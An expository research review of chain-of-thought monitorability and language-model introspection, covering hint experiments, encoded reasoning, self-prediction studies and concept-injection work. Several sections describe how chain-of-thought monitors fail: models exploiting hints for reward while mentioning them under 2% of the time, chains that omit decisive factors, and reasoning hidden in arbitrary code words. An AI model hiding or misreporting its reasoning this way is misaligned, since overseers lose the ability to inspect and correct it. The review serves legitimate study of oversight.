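If a model scores 90% on a task where shallow imitations can score at most 20%, every such imitation is at least 0.7 away from the model's real reasoning chains. The model therefore could not have produced those chains all at once, and their later parts must build on earlier ones.

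The Locality theorem covers the last step. The model reads its finished chain and answers in one pass, which is itself a shallow computation, so

$$\mathrm{succ}_n(\pi) \le \mathrm{dec}(\pi; d, s)$$

where dec is the best accuracy of a shallow circuit that sees the question and the finished chain. Any serial work has to happen while the model is writing.

He and colleagues tested the theorems on four-layer transformers that they trained from scratch on $A_5$. Models that wrote the running result after each move solved lists of every length up to 128 moves. When they replaced the chains, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. Models trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer also depended on their chains, scoring 71% to 80% with them and under 2% without. Models trained to answer without a chain could follow about 8 moves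 with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

Some of the failures come from training rather than from the limits the theorems describe. A single pass can in principle handle another group perfectly, but small models without a chain reached only 25% on it because training had not found the method. He and colleagues tested larger models by giving the open Qwen3 models the $A_5$ problem in words, as a series of rotations of an object. Qwen3-32B got 62% right for four rotations with its full chain, and no Qwen3 model exceeded 3% without one. But without a chain, the models did just as badly on the group that works like a clock, where a single pass could in principle reach 100%. Their dependence on writing therefore reflects what they had learned, not a limit of the architecture.

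Ordinary mathematics benchmarks have no known ceilings, so they can't settle what the architecture requires either, but they do show how much models rely on their chains. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, replacing the chain with filler lowered four open models' scores by 52 to 60 percentage points. Shuffling the chain's sentences lowered scores by at most 4.5 points. Scrambling its tokens did as much damage as erasing the chain, even though the correct answer still appeared in a third or more of the scrambled texts. So when the model answers, it may need little more from the chain than a sentence that contains the result.

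### When the hint itself needs working out

The amount of computation a hint requires can reconcile these results. A network can read "the answer is A" and favour A within a single forward pass, so the architecture does not force the chain to mention the hint. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 argument by Emmons and colleagues that the known failures all came from tasks a single pass can handle. In such tasks, the chain could be a rationalisation of an answer the network had already computed. When a task needs more than one pass, the network has to use the written steps to compute the answer, and Emmons and colleagues expected those steps to be open to inspection.

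The evaluation group METR tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It gave models mathematics questions that were too hard for them, together with clues of varying difficulty. One clue gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. If a model couldn't decipher a clue without writing but still answered correctly, it had presumably worked out the clue in its chain of thought. In 21,272 runs of this kind, METR found only three in which the model may have neither shown the steps nor mentioned the clue. Dhoot, in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, reports a similar pattern for 11 models from six families. The models followed simple hints unfaithfully at well above the baseline rate, but stayed close to that rate when the hints required computation.

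METR's standard is lenient. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and a model writes that it saw these numbers in a dream, then works out 23. METR counts this as faithful in a relaxed sense because the written reasoning contains the steps from the clue to the answer. Under a strict standard, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, the models were unreliable even with complex clues. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues, and it accepts that this may have made them more forthcoming. The experiment is good evidence that necessary steps appear in the text, but weaker evidence that a model will be truthful about where it got them.

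This result fits poorly with the output claim, because on long serial tasks, writing one token at a time puts the computation into the text, where a reader may be able to follow it.

### What a necessary chain can leave out

The theorems of He and colleagues do not require a chain to be readable. In the card problem, a model could write an arbitrary word for each of the 60 arrangements, such as "river" for CABDE and "seven" for CAEBD. The model could compute just as well with these words, but someone who didn't know the code would learn nothing from them. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt in which language models hid reasoning inside other text.

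Nor does a chain have to be complete. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) points out that a model may rely on its chain without putting all the relevant computation into it. Bürger and colleagues found clear cases of this. They asked Qwen3-8B to choose among ten thyroid conditions from a patient's age, sex, medication and laboratory values, and looked at cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of reaching the correct diagnosis without a chain. Then they removed one fact from the record at a time. If $p_{11}$ is the rate of correct diagnoses with the fact and $p_{01}$ the rate without it, the fact must have influenced at least this share of the correct answers:

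$$R = \frac{\max(0,\; p_{11} - p_{01})}{p_{11}}$$

For example, if the model is right in 50% of runs with the patient's sex included and in 40% without it, *R* is 0.2. In the experiment, sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and an entry about the hormone thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The chains almost never included either as a reason.

Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model used the chain for something else, such as converting units, and applied facts like the patient's sex separately when it answered. They took chains written without the fact, held the model's internal states for those chains fixed, and added the fact just before the model answered. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry, so most of the influence must have come in while the model was writing the chain. They do not know how, but a fact could slightly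 influence many steps without being the subject of any.

This contradicts the rule that a chain of thought can be trusted if the model needs it to reach the answer. Bürger and colleagues suggest a narrower rule, that a chain will reveal a factor if the model has to spend many consecutive forward passes on that factor in particular. METR's harder clues plausibly met this condition, but the patient's sex did not. This rule is still a hypothesis, and the study tested no model with more than 31 billion parameters.

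### Whether a chain of thought explains

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's answer. In a sample of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, they counted 244 that treated them as a way to interpret the model. They hold that a faithful chain must contain correct reasoning, contain statements that the answer depends on, and include all the relevant causes of the answer. The hint experiments are evidence that chains of thought can fail to meet the last requirement.

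They also cite silent corrections. For example, a model writes that the hypotenuse of a triangle is 16, then uses the correct value, 13, a few lines later without comment. Nothing in the written reasoning produces the 13, so the model must have computed it without writing that step down.

The demand for correct reasoning goes beyond the usual definition of faithfulness, which a true report of a bad argument would satisfy. Zaman and Srivastava reject the demand for completeness, but their position is closer to that of Barez and colleagues than the papers' titles suggest. Barez and colleagues do not ask for a one-to-one record of the internal computation, and Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that every chain is faithful. They still disagree about which omissions matter, and that depends on the question. A chain that leaves out the patient's sex may be a fair answer to someone who asks how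 the model interpreted the laboratory values, but it misleads a doctor who wants to know what the diagnosis depended on.

METR responds by treating the chain as a scratchpad instead of a narrative and asking what a reader can infer from it. It gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the question, the chain and the reply, but not the clue. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the runs in which a model had used a clue and 96.2% of those in which it had not. It did almost as well on the easy clues, which models often failed to acknowledge. A chain can therefore be good evidence about a model even when it is a poor self-explanation.

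When a model can do a task without writing out a step, its training determines whether the step appears. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes the chain of thought as a learned representation whose contents depend on the pressures that shape it, and reports that training aimed at the least informative chains made models' behaviour easier to predict on three benchmarks. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that rewarding only answers made chains only modestly more faithful before the gains levelled off. When this training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned the hints in under 2% of cases. These findings support the claim that training matters, but they don't show what happens when developers reward a model for reporting a hint's effect.

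## Whether a model knows its own behaviour better than an observer does

When Llama 2 correctly identified the words of a résumé that would change its verdict, it may have relied only on a good sense of how people judge résumés. One way to find out is to give a second model the same evidence and ask it the same question about Llama 2. If the second model answers equally well, Llama 2's report doesn't require inside information. If Llama 2 does better, it may have privileged access to itself. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates privileged access with hunger, which a person notices directly but others must infer from the person's face or words.

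If the observer does as well as the first model, the model's report may still be true, and the model may still have used its internal states to produce it. The tie shows only that an outsider could do as well without access to them. A better result for the model means little unless the observer had the same evidence and was equally able to use it, and most of the disputes below are about that condition.

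### Predicting one's own answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested this comparison experimentally. It defines a model M1 as knowing a fact through introspection if M1 reports the fact correctly and a stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not. "The second digit of 9 × 4 is 6" fails the test because many models can work it out. "I am bad at three-digit multiplication" might pass, unless M1's training data contained many corrections of its multiplication, from which M2 could draw the same conclusion.

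They tested the models on properties of M1's responses to hypothetical prompts. For example, they might ask for the second character of M1's response if it had to complete the sentence "Near the summits of Mount". If M1 would write "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". They asked for a property because a model asked for the response itself could ignore the hypothetical and complete the sentence. The models had to answer without a chain of thought.

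Before fine-tuning, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on datasets left out of the training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. For comparison, they fine-tuned other models on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted it with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted it with 36.6%. Each model predicted itself better than the other did, so general ability can't explain the gap. More data didn't close the gap either, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

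The self-trained models also estimated how likely their less common answers were, although their training examples contained only the most likely answer. Suppose a model, when asked for an animal, would write "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. It should then estimate a 70% chance that the second character of its answer is "a". On a task of this kind, training on the model's own behaviour reduced the average error in such estimates from 23.0 to 8.7, while training on another model's behaviour reduced it only to 21.3.

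Binder and colleagues then took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and changed its behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The new training data contained no hypothetical questions. The fine-tuning also changed how GPT-4o answered other prompts. Its self-predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had only memorised facts about itself in the first round of training, its predictions should have kept matching the old behaviour.

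Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Earlier layers compute "Fuji", as they would if the model were completing the sentence, and later layers pick out the "u". This would fit the models' failure to beat the guessing baseline when asked about the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of their response. Writing a review takes many forward passes, and the network can't run them all inside one. The models also had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway them. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

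The experiment supports the training claim, because the ability was weak until the model was trained for it. It also shows that a model that produces text one token at a time can still give information about itself that a trained observer lacks. But this information is about what the model would answer, and predicting the second character of an answer does not explain why the model would give it.

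### An advantage that similarity could explain

GPT-4o may have been a poor observer of Llama because the two models learn differently. A model trained on examples of its own behaviour will tend to generalise from them in the way it already behaves, even without introspecting. A fairer observer would be a model very similar to the one it observes. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) based their study, *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, on this idea.

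They tested 21 open models, with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and did not fine-tune them. In the first experiment, each item was a pair of sentences, usually differing by a word or so, of which only one was grammatical. The model's direct preference between sentences $S_1$ and $S_2$ is the difference in the log-probabilities it gives them:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

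The researchers also asked each model in words which of two sentences was better English, and measured how strongly it favoured one answer. If a model uses its own probabilities when it answers, its stated preferences should match those probabilities better than they match another model's. This should hold even when the two models are nearly identical, such as versions of OLMo 2 that differ only in their random starting weights.

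The researchers found no such effect. The more similar two models' probabilities were, the better one model's stated preferences matched the other's probabilities, but a model's stated preferences matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity would predict. A second experiment, on which of two words better continues a text, had the same result, even for random strings of words, where there is no right answer that could lead the models to agree.

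The control may be too strict. If a model's stated preferences were a noisy copy of its own probabilities, they would match a nearly identical model's probabilities almost as well, and the analysis could attribute the whole match to the similarity between the models. However, the match was weak even within a single model. In the grammar experiment the correlation never exceeded 0.25, so any copying was slight.

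Song, Mahowald and Hu point out that Binder and colleagues did not control for similarity beyond giving both models the same fine-tuning data. The two studies are still consistent, since Binder and colleagues also found little self-knowledge before fine-tuning. A natural next test would be to fine-tune a model nearly identical to Llama on Llama's behaviour. If it predicted that behaviour as accurately as Llama does, similarity would be enough to explain the advantage, but self-simulation would remain possible, because the other model might simulate its own answer, which would usually be the same as Llama's.

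Later results on other kinds of question are mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues from the same year that found privileged access in experiments with hints, where Binder and colleagues had found none. Its own experiment found no sign of privileged access. The researchers trained two models with about 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to judge claims about how their behaviour would change if a prompt changed. Training helped a great deal, but a model trained on the other's behaviour did as well as one trained on its own. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models their own measured record and asked them to predict how often they would behave in certain ways. The average correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same records, reached 0.28. The models also predicted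 themselves no better from their own record than from another model's. These negative results suggest that the advantage does not extend to every kind of question, but they don't refute the positive result of Binder and colleagues, which came from larger models and very short answers.

### Reading the temperature off the text

A model's sampling temperature controls how randomly it chooses each token. At a low temperature it nearly always picks the most probable token, and at a high one it often picks others. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comşa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini models to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge from it whether their temperature was high or low. With this prompt, a model could answer correctly. Comşa and Shanahan counted this as introspection in a "lightweight" sense, which requires an accurate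 report of an internal state and a causal process linking that state to the report.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, illustrate their objection with an example. Suppose someone takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the reading when they wake up. The person can now correctly report a fever. In the terms used earlier, the report is grounded, because the fever caused it, but not privileged, because anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer.

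They repeated the experiment with two GPT models and two Gemini models, at temperatures from 0 to 2. This time they asked for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs, which are creatures from a video game. Every model nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting. In a second study, they compared a model's judgement of its own temperature with the judgements of other models that saw only the prompt and the sentence. The model that wrote the sentence was no more accurate than the others, and none did better than chance.

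The transformer architecture makes this result expected. The sampling step applies the temperature after the last layer, so the setting never enters the network and the model can infer it only from the text. The case is therefore a good reason to reject the lightweight definition, but we can learn little from it about what models can report about their activations, because later positions can read those.

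Song, Lederman and colleagues propose a stricter definition. A process counts as introspection if it reveals a system's internal states more reliably than an outsider with no inside knowledge could with the same computation or less. The process can still produce errors.

This definition fits self-prediction poorly. An observer who wants to know the second character of Llama's response can give Llama the prompt and read the response, which takes no more work than asking Llama to predict it. Binder and colleagues acknowledge this, although Song, Lederman and colleagues still cite Binder's result as evidence of privileged access. The definition fits Claude's addition better. Researchers had to train a substitute network to find the two main routes Claude uses to add, so a model that could describe them accurately in a sentence would have a clear advantage over an observer.

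### Explanations that help someone else predict

In the studies described so far, models predicted their own behaviour. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether reading a model's explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour. If the explanation for a prediction of heart disease is the patient's age, the observer should expect a different answer for a much younger patient, and the researchers can check whether the model gives one.

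The observer is another language model, the predictor. It sees a question, the first model's answer and a related question, and predicts how the first model will answer the related question. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. If $A_{\text{without}}$ and $A_{\text{with}}$ are its accuracies, the normalized simulatability gain is

$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

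Suppose the predictor gets 70 of 100 cases right without explanations and 79 with them. The explanations reduce its errors from 30 to 21, so the score is 9/30, or 0.3. A score of 1 would mean that they eliminated every error. If the predictor got only 64 cases right with explanations, the score would be −0.2, and a negative score means that the explanations made its predictions worse.

The researchers scored 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about topics such as diabetes, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. Most of the related questions came from real records that differed from the original in at most two features. Every model's average gain over five predictors was positive, ranging from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. Claude Opus 4.5's explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 74.0% to 81.4%, a gain of 28.4%. Larger models did better within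 the Qwen 3 family, but the proprietary models showed no such trend.

The gain varied widely between subjects. It was 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse. In one dilemma, a self-driving car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. Its explanation never mentioned sex, the only thing that had changed.

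Mayne, Kang and colleagues call an explanation egregiously unfaithful if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. This happened in 15.1% of cases for the smallest Qwen 3 model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Cases count even if the predictors were also wrong without the explanation, so some may just have been hard to predict. Random variation in the models' answers explains only part of the remaining error. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached a gain of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% from the explanations.

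An explanation might help merely because it contains sensible remarks about heart disease. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The table shows the average gain for the three strongest models of each family:

| Model family | Gain with the model's own explanation | Gain with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
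| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations were better than borrowed ones in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. But the borrowed explanations produced about nine-tenths of the gain, so most of what helps the predictor is not specific to the model that wrote the explanation.

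Mayne, Kang and colleagues take the difference as evidence of privileged access. But their test is less demanding than that of Binder and colleagues, because the other model was explaining its own answer and had no examples of the behaviour of the model it stood in for. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave, but GPT-5.2 stressed the employee's short time at the company while Claude cited several factors, including low pay. Claude's explanation could hardly reveal how much weight GPT-5.2 gave to time at the company, though an observer that had seen thousands of GPT-5.2's decisions might have worked it out.

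A model might also take its explanation from reasoning it had already written, which would give it an advantage without any access to its activations. The Gemma 3 models, the only ones compared that write no such reasoning, still had an advantage, though the smallest. In a summary of the paper, Mayne, Kang and colleagues add that models may have learned facts about themselves in training, since information about its own abilities helps a model plan a long task.

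### Where the answer would change

A year earlier, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found a much less favourable result in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. They asked seven models for yes-or-no predictions about cases with only two to four features, such as whether a person of a given age and education earns more than $50,000. The 80 ages and 24 levels of education make 1,920 combinations, so the researchers could ask about all of them and map exactly where each model's answer changed.

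They then asked the model to alter a case so that its answer would change. An alteration is valid if the model does give the other answer when it sees the altered case in a new conversation. It is minimal if no smaller alteration would have worked. For a case *z*, the model's suggestion *z′* and the nearest case $z_M$ that really changes the answer, the overshoot is

$$ED = d(z, z') - d(z, z_M)$$

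where *d* is a distance that runs from 0 to 1 across the whole dataset.

When the researchers asked only for a change, nearly all the suggestions were valid but far too large. Suggestions from OpenAI's o3 were always valid, but they overshot by an average of 16% of the full range on income, 42% on house prices and 50% on heart disease. When asked what would make it value a house above $1.5 million, o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset in 46% of cases. It did value those houses above $1.5 million, but most people could have guessed that it would.

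When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little. On the income dataset, the average share of valid suggestions fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and datasets, only 14.9% of suggestions were the smallest change that would work. o3 identified the nearest of four cases in every one of 1,000 trials, so arithmetic was not its obstacle. Unstable answers were not the main problem either, since 91.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed suggestions on the income question failed under all 50 wordings the researchers tried.

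In 30 chains of thought from a version of DeepSeek-R1, the researchers found that the model never tried to predict its own answer. It often wrote about the decision boundary as if it were another model's. Instructing it to predict itself step by step raised its share of valid suggestions only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues point out that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation, which again fits the training claim.

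Both results can be true because they concern different degrees of precision. Suppose a model rates a patient with a blood pressure of 135 as high risk, and would change its answer at 118. If it explains that the blood pressure was too high, an observer can correctly predict a low-risk answer for a similar patient at 105. But if a doctor asks how far the pressure would have to fall to change the answer, the model might wrongly answer 125. Its explanation correctly identified a feature that matters and the direction of its effect, but not the threshold. Simulatability gain also counts any improvement over the predictor's unaided guesses, and even the best model's explanations left almost two-thirds of the errors uncorrected.

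### What behaviour can settle

Behavioural tests work well for claims about a decision rule. A single pair of cases can refute such a claim, as the swapped dilemma did for GPT-5.2's principle of not taking active measures. Many successful predictions can support the claim, but only for cases similar to those tested. When Mayne, Kang and colleagues let the related questions differ from the original in more features, Qwen3-32B's explanations improved predictions less.

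The same tests can't identify the mechanism, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. For example, carrying the 1 gives the same sums as the method Claude actually uses to add.

Even when a model clearly predicts its own behaviour better than an observer does, the reason may be unclear. The model could be simulating itself or using facts about itself that it learned in training, or the observer may be too different from the model to learn the same things. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* accepts that models predict themselves better because they have access to their own learned abstractions, but says this does not show explicit awareness of their own processing. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) likewise treats self-simulation as privileged access, but lists second-order computation, in which a model represents its own internal states, as a separate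 condition. For example, a model that works out the word "Fuji" and reads off its second letter, "u", needs to represent the word but does not need to represent that it is computing the word.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying networks' internals, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks but neither universal nor reliable. It recommends checking self-reports by intervention. To test a self-report that some feature drove an answer, researchers can suppress that feature inside the network, which should make the answer less likely if the report is correct. Prompts alone can't do this, because the test requires changing an internal state while the text stays the same.

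## Detecting a concept planted in the activations

To check whether a model can report its own activations, an experimenter has to know what those activations contain. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic solved this problem with concept injection, which means adding a pattern that stands for a known concept to a model's activations. He did this to several Claude models, left the text of the conversation unchanged, and asked the models whether they noticed anything.

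### How the experiment works

To obtain a pattern for bread, Lindsey gave a model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded the residual stream at one layer, at the last token before the reply. The recording reflects bread, but also much that all such requests have in common, such as the user's wish for a description. Lindsey therefore subtracted the average recording for 100 other words:

$$v_c = h(c) - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{w \in B} h(w)$$

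Here $h(c)$ is the recording for concept *c*, *B* is the set of 100 other words, and $v_c$ is the concept vector. To inject the concept, Lindsey added a multiple of this vector to the residual stream at the same layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, v_c$$

The number α is the injection strength. Strengths of 2 and 4 worked best, and much higher ones made the models incoherent.

Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half of the trials. Lindsey then asked, "Do you detect an injected thought?" and asked the model to name it. The injection began just before the question and lasted through the reply. Since the prompt was the same with and without an injection, a consistent difference in how the replies began had to come from the activations.

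A bread vector also makes a model more likely to write about bread. The model could then infer from its own strange remarks that somebody had planted the concept, as anyone reading the transcript could. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model claimed to detect a thought before it mentioned the concept, because at that point it had not yet written anything about bread to infer this from.

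Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect one. The models might have claimed detection only as a way to bring up the injected concept, so Lindsey tried a version that invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still reported injections in 18% of 50 trials.

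The ability depended heavily on the concept and the prompt. Abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" worked better than other words. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 replies suggested the model had recognised the injection. Lindsey also warns that only the detection and the concept's name can be checked. When a model adds that the thought felt "overly intense", that detail may be made up.

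### Four criteria for an introspective report

Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it meets four criteria. Accuracy requires that the report be faithful, and grounding requires that what it describes cause the report. Internality requires that this influence run through the activations and not through text the model has already written. A model that infers from its own odd replies that a user has manipulated it does not meet this criterion.

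The remaining criterion, metacognitive representation, is harder to test. Lindsey requires the report to come from an internal state that represents the thought as a thought. Suppose an experimenter stimulates the activations that make a model say "love" and asks what it is thinking about. The model might begin "I am thinking about" and then add "love" because that is now the most probable word. Its report would be accurate and grounded, and the model could not have inferred the answer from earlier text. Yet it may have registered nothing about its own state until it produced the word.

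This is why Lindsey asks the model whether there is a thought before asking what it is. A bread vector raises the probability of "bread" but has no obvious tendency to raise the probability of "yes". To answer yes, the network must compute something more, for example whether bread fits the rest of the conversation. Lindsey treats this as evidence of a metacognitive representation but acknowledges that the evidence is indirect.

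### Accepting a word that somebody else wrote

In another experiment, Lindsey showed the model a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asked which word came to mind. Lindsey then wrote the reply on the model's behalf, for example "bread", and asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Models typically called it an accident. When Lindsey injected the concept of the planted word at the sentence, before the reply, Opus 4.1 became more likely to say that it had meant the word. Injecting the concept afterwards, at the question, had no similar effect.

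The model's answer therefore depended on what its activations had held before the word appeared, which it could access only through the key-value cache. In one respect this is closer to self-explanation than detecting a thought is, because people also explain what they said by what they had in mind beforehand. But a single reply can combine a grounded report with an invented explanation. The planted state caused Opus 4.1 to claim that it meant the word, but the reason it gave for thinking of bread corresponded to nothing Lindsey had done.

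The effect was strongest at a layer just over halfway through the network, a different layer from the one where the detection experiment worked best. Lindsey's most mundane explanation is that the model has several separate circuits, each supporting one narrow ability.

### A signal that only the cache can carry

In Lindsey's detection experiment, the vector is still acting on the network while the model answers. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, while it processed a first exchange with fixed wording. They stopped the injection before asking the model whether anyone had injected a concept, but kept the cached states from the first exchange. Since the wording was the same with or without an injection, the model could detect one only by reading those cached states.

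At first, the model hardly seemed to detect the injected concept. The probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added a document to the prompt that explained how a transformer can read its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without. They also examined intermediate layers with the logit lens, a method that converts a layer's residual stream into word probabilities as if it were the last layer. Around layers 58 to 62 of 64, the probability of "yes" approached 100% after an injection, but the last two or three layers suppressed it.

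The cache also held information about which concept was planted. The researchers asked the model to choose the concept from a list of nine, so perfect choices would have conveyed log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. With the most favourable prompt, the choices visible at a late layer conveyed 1.66 bits. They were almost always right when the concept was "programming" and never right when it was "cats" or "bread".

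The model may not have needed the document's explanation. Its accuracy, averaged over trials with and without an injection, was about 70% with the document, but 84% when the researchers instead asked vaguely whether a concept seemed "particularly salient" and added meaningless text. It also did no worse when they falsely told it that they had changed its weights. In Llama-3.3-70B, the same document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below chance. The 39.9% figure is therefore good evidence that the path exists, but a poor measure of how well models in general can use it.

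### The components that carry the signal

Uzay Macar and colleagues traced part of this path in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, they analysed the network's perceptron blocks with trained features similar to those behind Claude's attribution graphs. Some features, which they call gates, push the model towards answering "No" and are most active when nothing has been injected. In the layers just above the injection, the injected vector activates other features, called evidence carriers, which suppress the gates, allowing the model to answer "Yes". There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, and different concepts activate different ones.

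To test this account, the researchers reset the top-ranked gates to their uninjected levels during an injection, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' injected levels into a run with no injection, the model gave a false positive in up to 25.1% of trials. The gates are therefore an important part of the mechanism but not all of it.

Naming the concept depends largely on components other than the gates. The researchers began the model's reply with words to the effect that it had detected a thought about something, then let the model finish the sentence. It named the concept 57.7% of the time, and 46.2% of the time after they reset the gates. Completing the sentence correctly is weak evidence of introspection, because the injected vector itself makes the right word more probable. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) reports that, under a similar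 procedure, Mamba-3, which is not a transformer, ranked the right word first for 49 of 101 concepts.

Models also appear to detect more planted concepts than they report. Developers often train them to deny having thoughts, and Macar and colleagues suspected that this suppresses true reports. When they removed the direction in Gemma's activations that drives refusals, detection at a lower injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. In another experiment, adding one trained vector to the network raised detection by about 75 percentage points for concepts absent from the training, with no false alarms. A model's denial is therefore poor evidence that it lacks the information.

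### Noticing something without knowing what

A model that reports an injected thought about bread seems to be reporting both that a thought was injected and that it is about bread. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that only the first part comes from introspection. They repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of usable replies but named the right concept in only 13.9%. For Llama, the figures were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials.

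Qwen guessed "apple" in 74.8% of its 4,733 wrong answers, and "apple" was also Llama's most common mistake. The other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. A model with partial access to the content might have made related guesses, such as "storm" for "lightning". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess, and that a correct guess comes from the vector pushing the reply towards the word it represents.

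Two further results fit this account. When the injection stopped at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected it almost as often as before but mentioned the concept much less, except after injections in the earlier layers. When the injection continued into the reply, wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words and correct ones later, after up to about 43 words for one layer. Apparently the vector took time to outweigh the model's tendency to say "apple".

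The nine-concept test of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues seems to contradict this, because no vector was being added to the activations when the model chose from the list. Lederman and Mahowald reply that a trace of the concept can persist in the cache without the model recognising it. A trace of "music" could make "music" the most probable choice, just as a recent mention of a violin might. The choices show that information about the concept reaches the output, but that information may bypass whatever detects the injection.

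### Whether an injection makes a model say yes to anything

The detection rates mean little if injection simply makes the model more likely to answer yes. Lindsey tested for this by injecting concepts before unrelated questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and found no increase in yes answers. Lederman and Mahowald used questions closer to the original. For many injection layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received a thought as that it had received one itself. Even at a layer where these rates differed clearly, it said it felt as though it had hands 29% of the time, and in 16.3% of coherent trials it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lederman and Mahowald still think the detection is real at such layers, because Qwen reported its own injections more often than it agreed to these other claims.

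*Introspection or entropy?*, a forum post about 14 open models, offers a more general explanation. In its experiments, injection weakened strong preferences between yes and no in either direction. Counting answers can hide this effect. Suppose a model's score for "yes" is 10 points below its score for "no" when it is asked whether the Earth is flat, and 2 points below when it is asked about an injected thought. If injection shrinks these gaps to 7 and 1, the probability of "yes" to the flat-Earth question rises from 0.005% to 0.09%, too small a change to notice in a few hundred trials. The probability of "yes" to the injection question rises from 12% to 27%, although that gap shrank by only 1 point instead of 3.

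On average across the 14 models, injection shifted the scores for the detection question no more than it shifted the scores for factual questions, although some models showed large differences in one direction or the other. The post also describes a mismatch test, in which the question names one concept and the experimenter injects another. Models were about as likely to say yes to a question about oceans when the injected concept was masquerades as when it was oceans.

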